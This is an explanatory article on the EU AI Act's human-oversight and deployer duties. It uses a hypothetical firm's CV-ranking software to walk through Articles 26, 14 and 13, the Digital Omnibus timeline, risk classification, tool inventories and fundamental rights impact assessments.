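# Human oversight of AI systems in daily use: how deployers monitor them and who is responsible

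## Who deploys AI and what the law asks of them

Human oversight of AI means that people who can understand, question, override and stop an AI system supervise it while it runs. Organisations that buy AI need such people as much as the companies that build it do, because some faults show up only in use, when the system receives data unlike anything its maker tested or staff give it work its maker never planned for. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, legally requires this supervision for the riskier systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, kept the requirement but moved its starting date.

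A hypothetical firm has 400 staff and 60 software subscriptions. One is for a recruitment package that ranks 2,400 job applications a month, of which the firm rejects 1,800. The software company that sells the package is its *provider*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 3 of the Act, which defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. The firm that subscribes is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. The definition excludes private use, so a recruiter who uses a chatbot at home to plan a holiday is not a deployer.

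Article 3 does not define the other two roles. Suppose the firm assigns a senior recruiter to supervise the package. That recruiter is the *overseer*, short for what the Act describes as a natural person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight. The applicants are the *affected persons*, and the Act covers those located in the Union. All 2,400 applicants count, including the 600 the firm does not reject, because the package ranked them too.

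The Act's requirements depend on a system's risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides into four levels. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, the next level, are lawful but carry the strictest duties. A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as hiring, exam scoring or credit scoring, or if it is part of a product regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. All other systems pose minimal or no risk, and the Act requires little of those who use them. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high risk, so the firm's package belongs in that class, although classifying a particular tool takes more steps than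 reading a list of examples.

### The twelve paragraphs of Article 26

Article 26 sets out the main duties of deployers of high-risk systems. The recitals, the Act's explanatory preamble, explain why buyers have duties at all, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* prints them alongside the article. Risks can come both from how a provider designs a system and from how a customer uses it. According to Recital 93, deployers are "best placed" to understand the concrete use and the people it affects, so they can spot dangers that nobody foresaw during development. For instance, the provider of the recruitment package cannot know that many of this firm's applicants write in their second language.

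The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. In plain words, and with the article's own numbering, it comes to this:

1. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to make sure that its staff use the system as the instructions for use prescribe.
2. It must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and it must support them. A recruiter who can see the ranking but may not depart from it lacks the authority.
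3. Duties under other laws continue alongside these two. The deployer also stays free to organise its own people and resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated.
4. So far as the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The firm controls the job description and the application form, though not what applicants write in it.
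5. The deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the provider's own reporting rules, including their deadlines, apply to the deployer. Banks and other regulated financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.
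6. The deployer must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, so far as it controls them, for a period that suits the intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
7. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. An employee who applies for an internal vacancy through the package would seem to be one of those workers.
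8. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems. If they find that a system they plan to use is missing from the EU database, they may not use it.
9. Where data protection law requires an impact assessment, the deployer must draw on the information that the provider supplied with the system.
10. This paragraph concerns the police. A force that searches recorded material for a suspect by face or other biometric traits must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, with a narrow exception for the first identification of a suspect.
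11. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people so. For the firm this means a notice to every applicant.
12. The deployer must cooperate with the authorities when they act on the system.

Paragraphs 8 and 10 do not apply to a private employer, and the firm can meet several of the others through its existing routines. Paragraph 5 is more demanding than it looks because the duty to suspend arises when the system may be dangerous even when used correctly. A deployer therefore cannot defend a bad pattern in its rejections by showing that everyone followed the manual, and someone has to check for such patterns.

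The list sets no numerical standard for how much oversight the firm must provide, such as a minimum time per application, a ratio of overseers to decisions or a share of errors that an overseer has to catch. The amended Article 96 directs the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26, and these may fill some of the gaps.

### The provider makes oversight possible, the deployer carries it out

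Article 14, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, is the provider's counterpart to Article 26. It requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when customers use the system as intended and when they misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. In every case, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its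 accuracy warrants.

So the provider of the recruitment package must give the firm a screen where a recruiter can open any application, see its rank and change it. The firm owes its applicants a recruiter who knows how to use that screen and has the time and permission to do so. If the package shows recruiters only its top 600 candidates, training can't help them find a good applicant whom the software wrongly left out, and the fault lies in the design. If the package has all the necessary controls but the firm's managers expect recruiters to accept the ranking, the provider has met Article 14 but the firm falls short of Article 26.

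The instructions for use connect the two articles. They describe the oversight measures the provider has indicated, and paragraphs 1, 3 and 5 of Article 26 all depend on them. Vague instructions therefore weaken the deployer's oversight too, since the firm has less to follow and less to monitor the system against.

### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties binds the firm yet, though other parts of the AI Act already apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It sets two start dates for the high-risk duties, and the date for each system depends on which annex makes it high-risk.

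| Date | What applies | What it means for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; AI literacy (Article 4), in softer wording since 27 July 2026 | It may not use a prohibited system, and it must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI |
| Since 2 August 2026 | Transparency (Article 50) | It must, for example, disclose deepfakes that it produces |
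| Since 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; the marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | It may not use AI to make such material; the marking duty falls on providers |
| From 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including Articles 14 and 26 | It must meet the deployer duties for the recruitment package |
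| From 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems, including Articles 14 and 26 | This matters only if it uses AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device |

Separate transitional rules cover high-risk systems already on the market on these dates. The transparency rules already bind deployers as well as providers. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 31 July 2026 that it would start enforcing them from 2 August, and that it has published guidance on their scope. Following a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content is one way to comply.

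The high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I, so the delays are sixteen and twelve months respectively. In the recitals, the European Union's legislature explains that the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were not ready, nor was other guidance. Member states had also been slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for assessing systems. The legislature reasoned that keeping the original schedule would have raised costs without justification. The European standards bodies had indeed missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. One standard, on quality management for providers, appeared in October 2026, while the others for high-risk systems were still in development.

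These reasons apply more to providers than to deployers, since a firm can name an overseer or keep logs for six months without a European standard. Still, applying Article 26 early on its own would have made little sense, because deployers would have had to carry out oversight measures that providers did not yet have to supply.

Critics of the changes want opposite things. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels merely gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing the requirements does not reduce them. On oversight, at least, she is right that the requirements remain, since the amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists by article, change neither Article 14 nor Article 26. The European Parliament presented that continuity as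 a merit. Its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes measures that help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Civil society groups want no further weakening of the Act, and in November 2026 they urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The new dates have not changed so far. The European Parliament's timeline still showed them on 21 October 2026, and Uuk's newsletter of 24 November did not include a further postponement among its headline developments. A firm that starts preparing in December 2026 has about a year before Article 26 applies to its recruitment software.

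### In the loop and on the loop

During that year the firm has to settle what its overseer will do. People often call for "a human in the loop", but they use the phrase for very different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting them by the person's causal role. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override them. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

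A single setting in the recruitment package can move a recruiter from being in the loop to being on the loop. If the package sends no rejection until a recruiter confirms it, the recruiter is in the loop, however routine the click becomes, because confirmation is mandatory. With 1,800 rejections a month, this means about 90 confirmations every working day. If the package instead sends each rejection after two days unless a recruiter objects, the recruiter is on the loop. They may read the same applications on the same screen, but rejections go out even on a day when everyone is ill. An influential scale of automation published in 2000 by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens places approval and veto at adjacent levels, five and six. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats a difference in kind as just another step.

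On-the-loop oversight also varies in timing. The recruiter with a two-day veto can still stop an individual rejection. A manager who reviews last month's rejections and adjusts the settings is too late to help those applicants, whose letters have gone out, but can help later ones. Overseers can also set limits beforehand, such as a rule that the package may never reject an application whose file it could not read, and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux call these modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. They expect anticipatory oversight to matter most for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, often too fast for anyone to catch an individual action.

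Which label fits depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Suppose the firm's recruiters personally choose whom to interview, but work down the ranking from the top and stop when they have enough names. They are in the loop for invitations, but the ranking alone in effect determines the outcome for the applicant in place 2,000, whose file nobody opens. A firm could still sincerely say that humans make every hiring decision.

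Baum and Laux place oversight on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who approves 90 rejections a day without judging any of them is in the loop but oversees nothing. The distinction also separates two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take this as a demand for a person in the loop, which a perfunctory gatekeeper could satisfy on paper. The AI Act's standard of effective oversight requires more than presence, and Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run on-the-loop arrangement may protect people better. The firm can use their taxonomy to see what a given arrangement does when nobody acts, but cannot rely on it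 to show what an authority will accept, because the argument is conceptual and they say expressly that they are not interpreting the Act's own terms.

The same person can hold both positions. A recruiter who must confirm each rejection may also be expected to notice when the hiring software is going wrong. Baum and Laux accept this but warn that people who help run a process lose some of the distance they need to judge it and risk automation bias. They suggest a second, independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or software that flags where the recruiter disagrees with an independent benchmark.

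A broader definition came out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, someone has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, which a signature on a form is not enough to show. The definition does not depend on a person's causal position, so a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient counts as an overseer. It is compatible with the narrower one if "user" and "overseer" are treated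 as roles that the same radiologist can fill.

Gaube and colleagues divide the work into at least three layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, systemic overseers watch for trends across many, and compliance overseers check that legal and contractual requirements are met. They tried the scheme on paper in four fields, including hiring with software that transcribes applicants' video interviews and rates their suitability. There the real-time overseer looks for poor sound, or for an accent that the software transcribes badly, and if necessary ignores the rating and assesses the applicant independently. The systemic overseer tracks how ratings shift between groups of applicants and can stop the rating software. Writing the roles down showed that the plan named two overseers, each of whom might leave the responsibility to the other. The exercise did not study a working recruitment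 office, but the invented firm could easily make the same mistake. If it appoints two senior recruiters to oversee the software, it should record which of them checks individual rejections and which watches for changes in the pattern.

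## Reviewing software subscriptions for AI and for the duties it brings

The firm knows that its recruitment package uses AI, but it does not yet know how many of its other 59 subscriptions do. Until it finds out, it cannot name overseers for those that do, keep their logs or inform the staff they affect. The AI Act does not expressly require a deployer to keep an inventory, but a deployer cannot follow most of Article 26 without one.

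### Finding the tools

Payment records are the easiest place to start. Invoices, company-card statements and expense claims show the tools that the firm pays for, but they miss free ones, and a reseller's invoice may combine several products in one line. Single sign-on, which lets staff open many programs with one company login, records which programs people open and which outside sites they have joined with a work account, but it misses anything with its own password. Network logs and lists of browser extensions show free chatbots used on company laptops but not on private phones, so the firm has to ask staff about those.

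Suppose the ledger lists 54 of the 60 subscriptions and the sign-on records show another five. The last one appears only in the staff survey, because a sales manager pays for it privately. The network logs add no subscriptions but show regular visits to two free chatbots and a translation site. To find such tools, the firm needs only a count of visits per site. A history of what each employee reads is personal data, and in some member states an employer needs the works council's agreement to collect it.

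A list of software products can miss AI systems, because suppliers add AI to software that the customer already has. In January 2025, for example, Google included its Gemini assistant, previously sold as an extra, in the business editions of its office suite, Workspace. A customer that had reviewed Workspace in 2024 had a different product a year later, but the only change in its accounts was a new price. Customers can find signs of such additions in release notes, in the administrator's settings and in the supplier's list of subprocessors (the other companies that handle customers' data), where the name of an AI company may newly appear.

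Staff are unreliable at reporting AI that is built into other software. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (Gallup, 2025) reports a survey of about 4,000 adults on their use of six common kinds of product that contain AI, such as navigation apps and streaming services. In the previous week, 99% had used at least one, but nearly two-thirds did not realise they had used AI. These were consumer products, so the figures do not apply directly to offices, but they are a good reason not to base the inventory on asking staff "Do you use AI?"

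Employees who use unapproved AI know they are doing so and may not want to admit it. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 57% said they had hidden their use or passed off AI output as their own. The first figure overstates unapproved use because it includes misuse of approved tools, and the survey is old given how fast AI use changes. Because so many employees hide their use, an internal survey will probably undercount it unless they can answer without fear of punishment. The firm will probably learn more if it promises not to punish honest answers and asks about specific tasks, such as "What did you last use to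 translate a letter?"

### Five questions for each tool

Once the firm has the list, it can ask the same questions about every tool, in an order that rules out most tools early.

1. *Is it an AI system?* Under Article 3 of the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A macro that applies fixed rules written by a person does not. The word "smart" in a brochure settles nothing either way.
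2. *Is any use of it prohibited?* This comes before the high-risk question because a prohibition prevails over it, and no amount of oversight makes a banned use lawful. In ordinary office software the likeliest problem is emotion recognition.
3. *Is it high-risk?* The firm compares the tool's intended purpose with the uses in Annex III and checks whether the tool is part of a regulated product under Annex I.
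4. *Does Article 50 apply?* These transparency rules are separate from the high-risk class, so a tool can fall under both. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, tell people when they expose them to lawful emotion recognition, and label some AI-written texts on matters of public interest.
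5. *Who is the provider?* It is usually the company whose name is on the product, which may be neither the reseller on the invoice nor the maker of the underlying model. A deployer can also become the provider itself, for instance by putting its own name on a high-risk system.

The third question causes most of the difficulty. The fullest guidance on it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably rely on them. The public could comment until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary on its help-desk site. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter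 EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The Commission's site still presents the text as a draft, so a firm that classifies its tools in December 2026 should note which version it used.

The European Commission's draft makes the provider responsible for deciding whether a system is high-risk, under the supervision of the market surveillance authority. The firm still has to ask whether the system is high-risk, because the answer determines whether Article 26 applies to the firm and the provider may have misclassified the system.

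Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which includes what the provider writes in its sales material as well as in the manual. A provider therefore cannot advertise a tool for shortlisting candidates and exclude recruitment in its terms of service. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft counts those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It warns that this "may set a high bar" for general-purpose AI providers, many of which mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing.

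The European Commission explains that having a human make the final decision, which suppliers also like to mention, has no bearing on whether a system falls under Annex III, because it does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for that oversight to take a system out of the high-risk class. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor enough for one of the exceptions in Article 6(3).

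### The exceptions, and why profiling rules them out

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose use is listed in Annex III if the system meets one of four conditions. All four are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly. Its examples, mostly from employment, show which systems it thinks qualify and which do not.

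| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register; scheduling interviews | Ranking or scoring; sorting documents into "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing a promotion report after the manager has decided | Checking a person's decision and proposing a substantially different one |
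| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Auditing old hiring decisions for bias with anonymised data | Assessing the recruiters' personal characteristics while they are still hiring |
| Preparatory task | Converting file formats; sorting degrees into standard categories | Giving a specific recommendation on a case |

Small differences in design can determine whether a tool is high-risk. Under the draft, a program that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications listed by a recruiter is exempt. If the program works out the necessary qualifications itself from a rough outline of the job, it is high-risk, because the qualifications help decide who gets hired. A searchable database of CVs is also exempt, but the draft calls it a narrow procedural task while citing the letter of the exemption for preparatory tasks, an error that a final version should correct.

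No exception applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. AI is always automated, so in practice the provider has to check whether the system processes personal data and whether it does so to evaluate someone. Predicting who will do well in a job is profiling, but merely grouping people by age or height need not be. The rule makes sense because the exceptions are for systems that do not affect the substance of a decision, and a judgment about the person is usually that substance. The rule protects staff as well as applicants, so the tool in the table that assesses recruiters does not qualify for an exception, although looking for deviations from past decisions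 otherwise would.

A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a product into harmless parts. If a CV reader, a matching module and a sorting screen together influence who gets an interview, the European Commission treats them as one system, even if the CV reader alone would be exempt. The same applies to AI agents that link many small actions towards a high-risk purpose.

The exceptions are cruder than they look because they include no separate test of whether a system is dangerous. A system that meets a condition is exempt even if some risk remains, and a ranking tool is not exempt even if it has a spotless record. This makes the rule quicker to apply than an open-ended assessment of harm, but it also gives providers a good reason to describe what their software does in modest terms.

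If a provider's exemption holds, neither the provider nor the deployer has the high-risk duties. The provider must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in a public EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the form but kept the registration requirement, which the European Union calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The Commission encourages deployers to look up the entry. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, the authority can fine the provider and require it to comply.

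### Five of the sixty subscriptions

The table applies the five questions to five of the firm's tools. It assumes that the spam filter learns from examples, as most now do.

| Tool | AI system? | Prohibited use? | High-risk? | Article 50? | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | Yes | No | Yes, recruitment | Not for ranking | The recruitment software company |
| Meeting transcriber | Yes | Yes, emotion detection on staff | Not as a plain transcriber | Not for the firm, once emotion detection is off | The transcription company |
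| Customer chatbot | Yes | No | Not for ordinary enquiries | Yes | The chatbot supplier, if it sells the bot under its own name |
| Office assistant | Yes | No | Depends on the supplier's documents | For some published content | The assistant's supplier |
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No | The e-mail supplier |

The CV ranker is the simplest case. The European Commission's draft classifies such a tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. The tool also profiles applicants, so no exception can apply.

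The transcriber needs attention this week because the ban on inferring emotions at work is already in force, with exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which under the AI Act includes voices, faces, posture and even typing rhythm. If the transcriber infers staff members' moods from their voices, the firm must turn that function off for everyone, or stop using the tool if it cannot. Inferring tone from a written transcript does not count as using biometric data. But if the supplier offers managers an "engagement" score for each employee, the tool probably becomes high-risk because it monitors behaviour at work. Under the draft, feedback that only the employee sees would not make the tool high-risk.

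The same distinction applies to software that the firm might buy to detect unapproved AI use. The Commission excludes systems that an employer uses purely to protect property and company assets. That exclusion no longer applies if the software gives each employee a risk score that managers also use in appraisals.

For the chatbot, the firm should check that customers can tell they are talking to a machine. It should also check for add-ons that analyse customers' mood. The Act counts analysing mood from callers' voices as emotion recognition, but not analysing it from typed messages. Outside workplaces and schools, this voice analysis is lawful but high-risk, and the firm must tell callers about it. If the software also analyses the voice of an employee on the call, that part is banned.

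The office assistant is the hardest of the five to classify. Staff use it to write e-mails and summarise documents, which Annex III does not cover, but the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, not on how one customer uses it. If the supplier's website shows a manager comparing candidates with the assistant, the draft guidelines point to a high-risk classification. Read literally, they would give the firm deployer duties for a tool that most of its 400 staff use for correspondence. It is unclear whether the Commission wants this result, and the final guidelines may soften it. Meanwhile, the firm can ask the supplier for a written position and forbid staff to use the assistant to rank applicants or appraise colleagues. The ban matters even if the supplier has properly excluded those uses, because a recruiter who pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five may have given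 the tool a new, high-risk purpose.

The remaining tool is the spam filter, which the Commission's overview of the Act gives as an example of minimal risk. It may well block a job application now and then, but nobody intends it to select candidates, so one line in the register is enough.

### How well organisations classify their own systems

This procedure depends on organisations judging their own software honestly and correctly, and the record so far is not encouraging. The earliest figures come from *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe (2023), a German non-profit, tested the draft Act on 106 AI systems used in companies. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the remaining 40%. Much of the doubt concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety.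 Legislators have since changed the text, and the 2026 guidelines answer some of the questions, so the 40% is a poor guide to today's rate. However, the institute's specialists had more expertise and time than a purchasing department will have.

Many organisations use AI systems without assessing their risks. For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations which AI systems they used or were trying out, and they reported 433. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only 5% of the systems were in the government's public register of algorithms. The Court relied on what the organisations told it, so the 433 leaves out any systems they overlooked.

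Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and sex bias, to publish the results and to notify candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may have broken the law, had no such tool or decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and an outsider cannot tell which.

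In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller then examined how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, though they did not prove any violations.

Nobody can know how often providers will misapply the EU's exceptions until the rules take effect, but the incentives resemble New York's. A provider that exempts its system avoids compliance costs for itself and its customers, so neither has much reason to question the exemption. The EU requires providers to register exemptions, which gives outsiders a record to check that New York's law does not. An easy safeguard within the firm is to have two people classify the tools separately and compare their answers. Where they disagree,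 or where both rely on a supplier's claim of exemption, the firm should read the provider's reasoning or ask the Commission's AI Act help desk.

### Systems already on the market

A high-risk system may also be exempt from the new duties because of its age. Under Article 111(2), as amended, if a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly from that date. On a plain reading, if the recruitment package stays as it is, neither its provider nor the firm will have to meet the high-risk duties in December 2027 or later. The bans on prohibited uses, the GDPR and discrimination law apply regardless. The exemption is not indefinite for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

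Under the recitals to the Omnibus, the relevant date is when the first unit of the same "type and model" was sold, not when the firm signed its own contract. If the provider lawfully sold the package to one European customer before the deadline, a company that subscribes in 2029 benefits too, provided the design is still the same. For Annex III systems the deadline is 2 December 2027, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same date. The relevant passage in the Commission's draft guidelines still gives 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus has superseded.

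The rule suits a machine that stays the same after it leaves the factory, but subscription software changes every few weeks. Suppose the provider of the CV ranker releases three updates in early 2028. The first corrects a bug in how the ranker reads dates, which is surely not a significant change. The second adds scoring of video interviews, which almost surely is. The third replaces the language model behind the ranking with a newer one, and this might or might not count as significant. The screens, the manual and the stated purpose stay the same, but a third of the applicants move noticeably up or down, and one might drop from place 500 to place 900.

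The legal texts give limited guidance on which changes end an older system's protection. Recital 39 of the Omnibus protects a system as long as its design "remains unchanged", a condition that even the bug fix would break, but then says that a "significant change" ends the protection. Orrick writes "substantially modified" instead, which is a separate term in the Act but a fair paraphrase, because a recital to the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements before sale) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system never went through such an assessment, so there is no list of foreseen changes to compare the new model against, and nobody has established that the system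 complied in the first place.

Providers can exploit the gap by launching products before the deadline and describing later changes as maintenance. More worryingly, a careful provider might delay a real improvement, such as a correction for bias, for fear of losing the exemption. The firm can do little about either, since it sees only what the provider chooses to announce. Because an overnight update could end the exemption, the firm would be wise to prepare for December 2027 as if the rules will apply, and to record which version it is using on that date in case anyone asks whether the exemption applies.

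### What to ask the supplier and what to write down

Most of what the firm needs for its answers is in the supplier's hands. A single request can cover it:

- the intended purpose, and any uses that the supplier excludes
- every AI function in the product, whether it is on by default, and whether an administrator can turn it off
- the supplier's own classification, with the written assessment and the EU database entry if it relies on an exception
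- whether the product profiles people or uses voices, faces or other biometric data
- the instructions for use, including known weaknesses
- the underlying AI model, its maker, and where customers' data go
- the date on which the product first went on the EU market, the current version and a history of design changes
- how much notice the supplier gives before it changes the model or adds an AI function

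Some suppliers will not answer all of this, which hardly matters for the spam filter. If the provider of the CV ranker will not state its classification, the firm should record the refusal and consider it when the contract comes up for renewal. The contract determines how much a customer can insist on.

The register can be a spreadsheet. Each entry needs the product and version, the supplier and provider, the person in the firm responsible for the tool, what staff use it for and whom it affects. It also needs the AI functions and their settings, the answers to the five questions with a reason for each, the supplier's documents, the overseer if there is one, and the date of the next review. The reasons matter most, because whoever inherits the spreadsheet needs them to know what would change an answer. For example, the transcriber's entry should read "not high-risk because emotion detection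 is off for all accounts and managers receive no individual scores; checked 4 December 2026" rather than only "not high-risk".

The firm should ask the questions about a tool again after any of four events. A *new feature* may bring in a prohibited or high-risk function, as emotion detection did for the transcriber. A *new purpose* usually comes from the firm's own staff, for example when a team leader starts to use meeting summaries in appraisals. A *new model* can change the results while the screens look the same. A *new contract term* may redefine the intended purpose or allow the supplier to train on the firm's data. Nobody may notice these events at the time, so a yearly check of every entry is a reasonable backstop. The law can also change, as the Commission must review the Annex III list every year and can add uses to it.

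### When a fundamental rights impact assessment is needed

Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must also complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* under Article 27. This is a written account of how the system could harm rights such as privacy or equal treatment and what the deployer will do about it. According to *Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for all Annex III systems except those in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

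The firm is a private employer and provides no public services, so it does not have to carry out this assessment for its CV ranker, however many applicants the ranker affects. A private company that runs a public hospital would have to carry one out for the same software. The firm would also have to do so if it began to offer customers payment by instalments and used AI to score their credit, but that assessment would cover only the credit scoring.

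On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment, which its AI Office had prepared with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). That paragraph asks the deployer to describe

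1. the process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which categories of people the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, given what the provider has disclosed
5. how it will carry out human oversight according to the instructions for use
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain

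An explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and update their answers if any element changes. The duty starts with the other Annex III duties.

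Deployers need such help. FRA (2025), the agency that advised on the template, found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically and know little about which rights are at stake. A questionnaire can remind a deployer to consider people with disabilities, for example, but it cannot explain how a ranking model treats gaps in a CV. The deployer depends on the provider for that information, which makes the fourth question the hardest to answer well.

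If a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR already answers part of the questionnaire, the Omnibus lets deployers refer to it or copy the relevant passages. The firm will very likely have to carry out such an assessment for its CV ranker, because the ranker systematically evaluates people and strongly influences whether they get a job. The firm could use the Commission's questions about affected groups, oversight and complaints in that assessment, even though Article 27 does not require it to answer them.

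## How responsibility is divided between supplier and deployer

Several of the firm's duties for its recruitment package depend on the supplier's instructions for use, so the firm has to know what those instructions must contain.

### What the instructions must contain

*Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*, an online copy of the provision, requires every high-risk system to come with "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which follows the Act as amended in July 2026, summarises the aim as letting deployers understand the system's output and use it appropriately. At a minimum, the instructions must cover

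- the provider's identity and contact details
- the intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, with the metrics used and anything known to lower them
- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs
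- where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret and explain the output
- changes to the system that the provider planned when it first assessed conformity
- the human oversight measures
- the necessary hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

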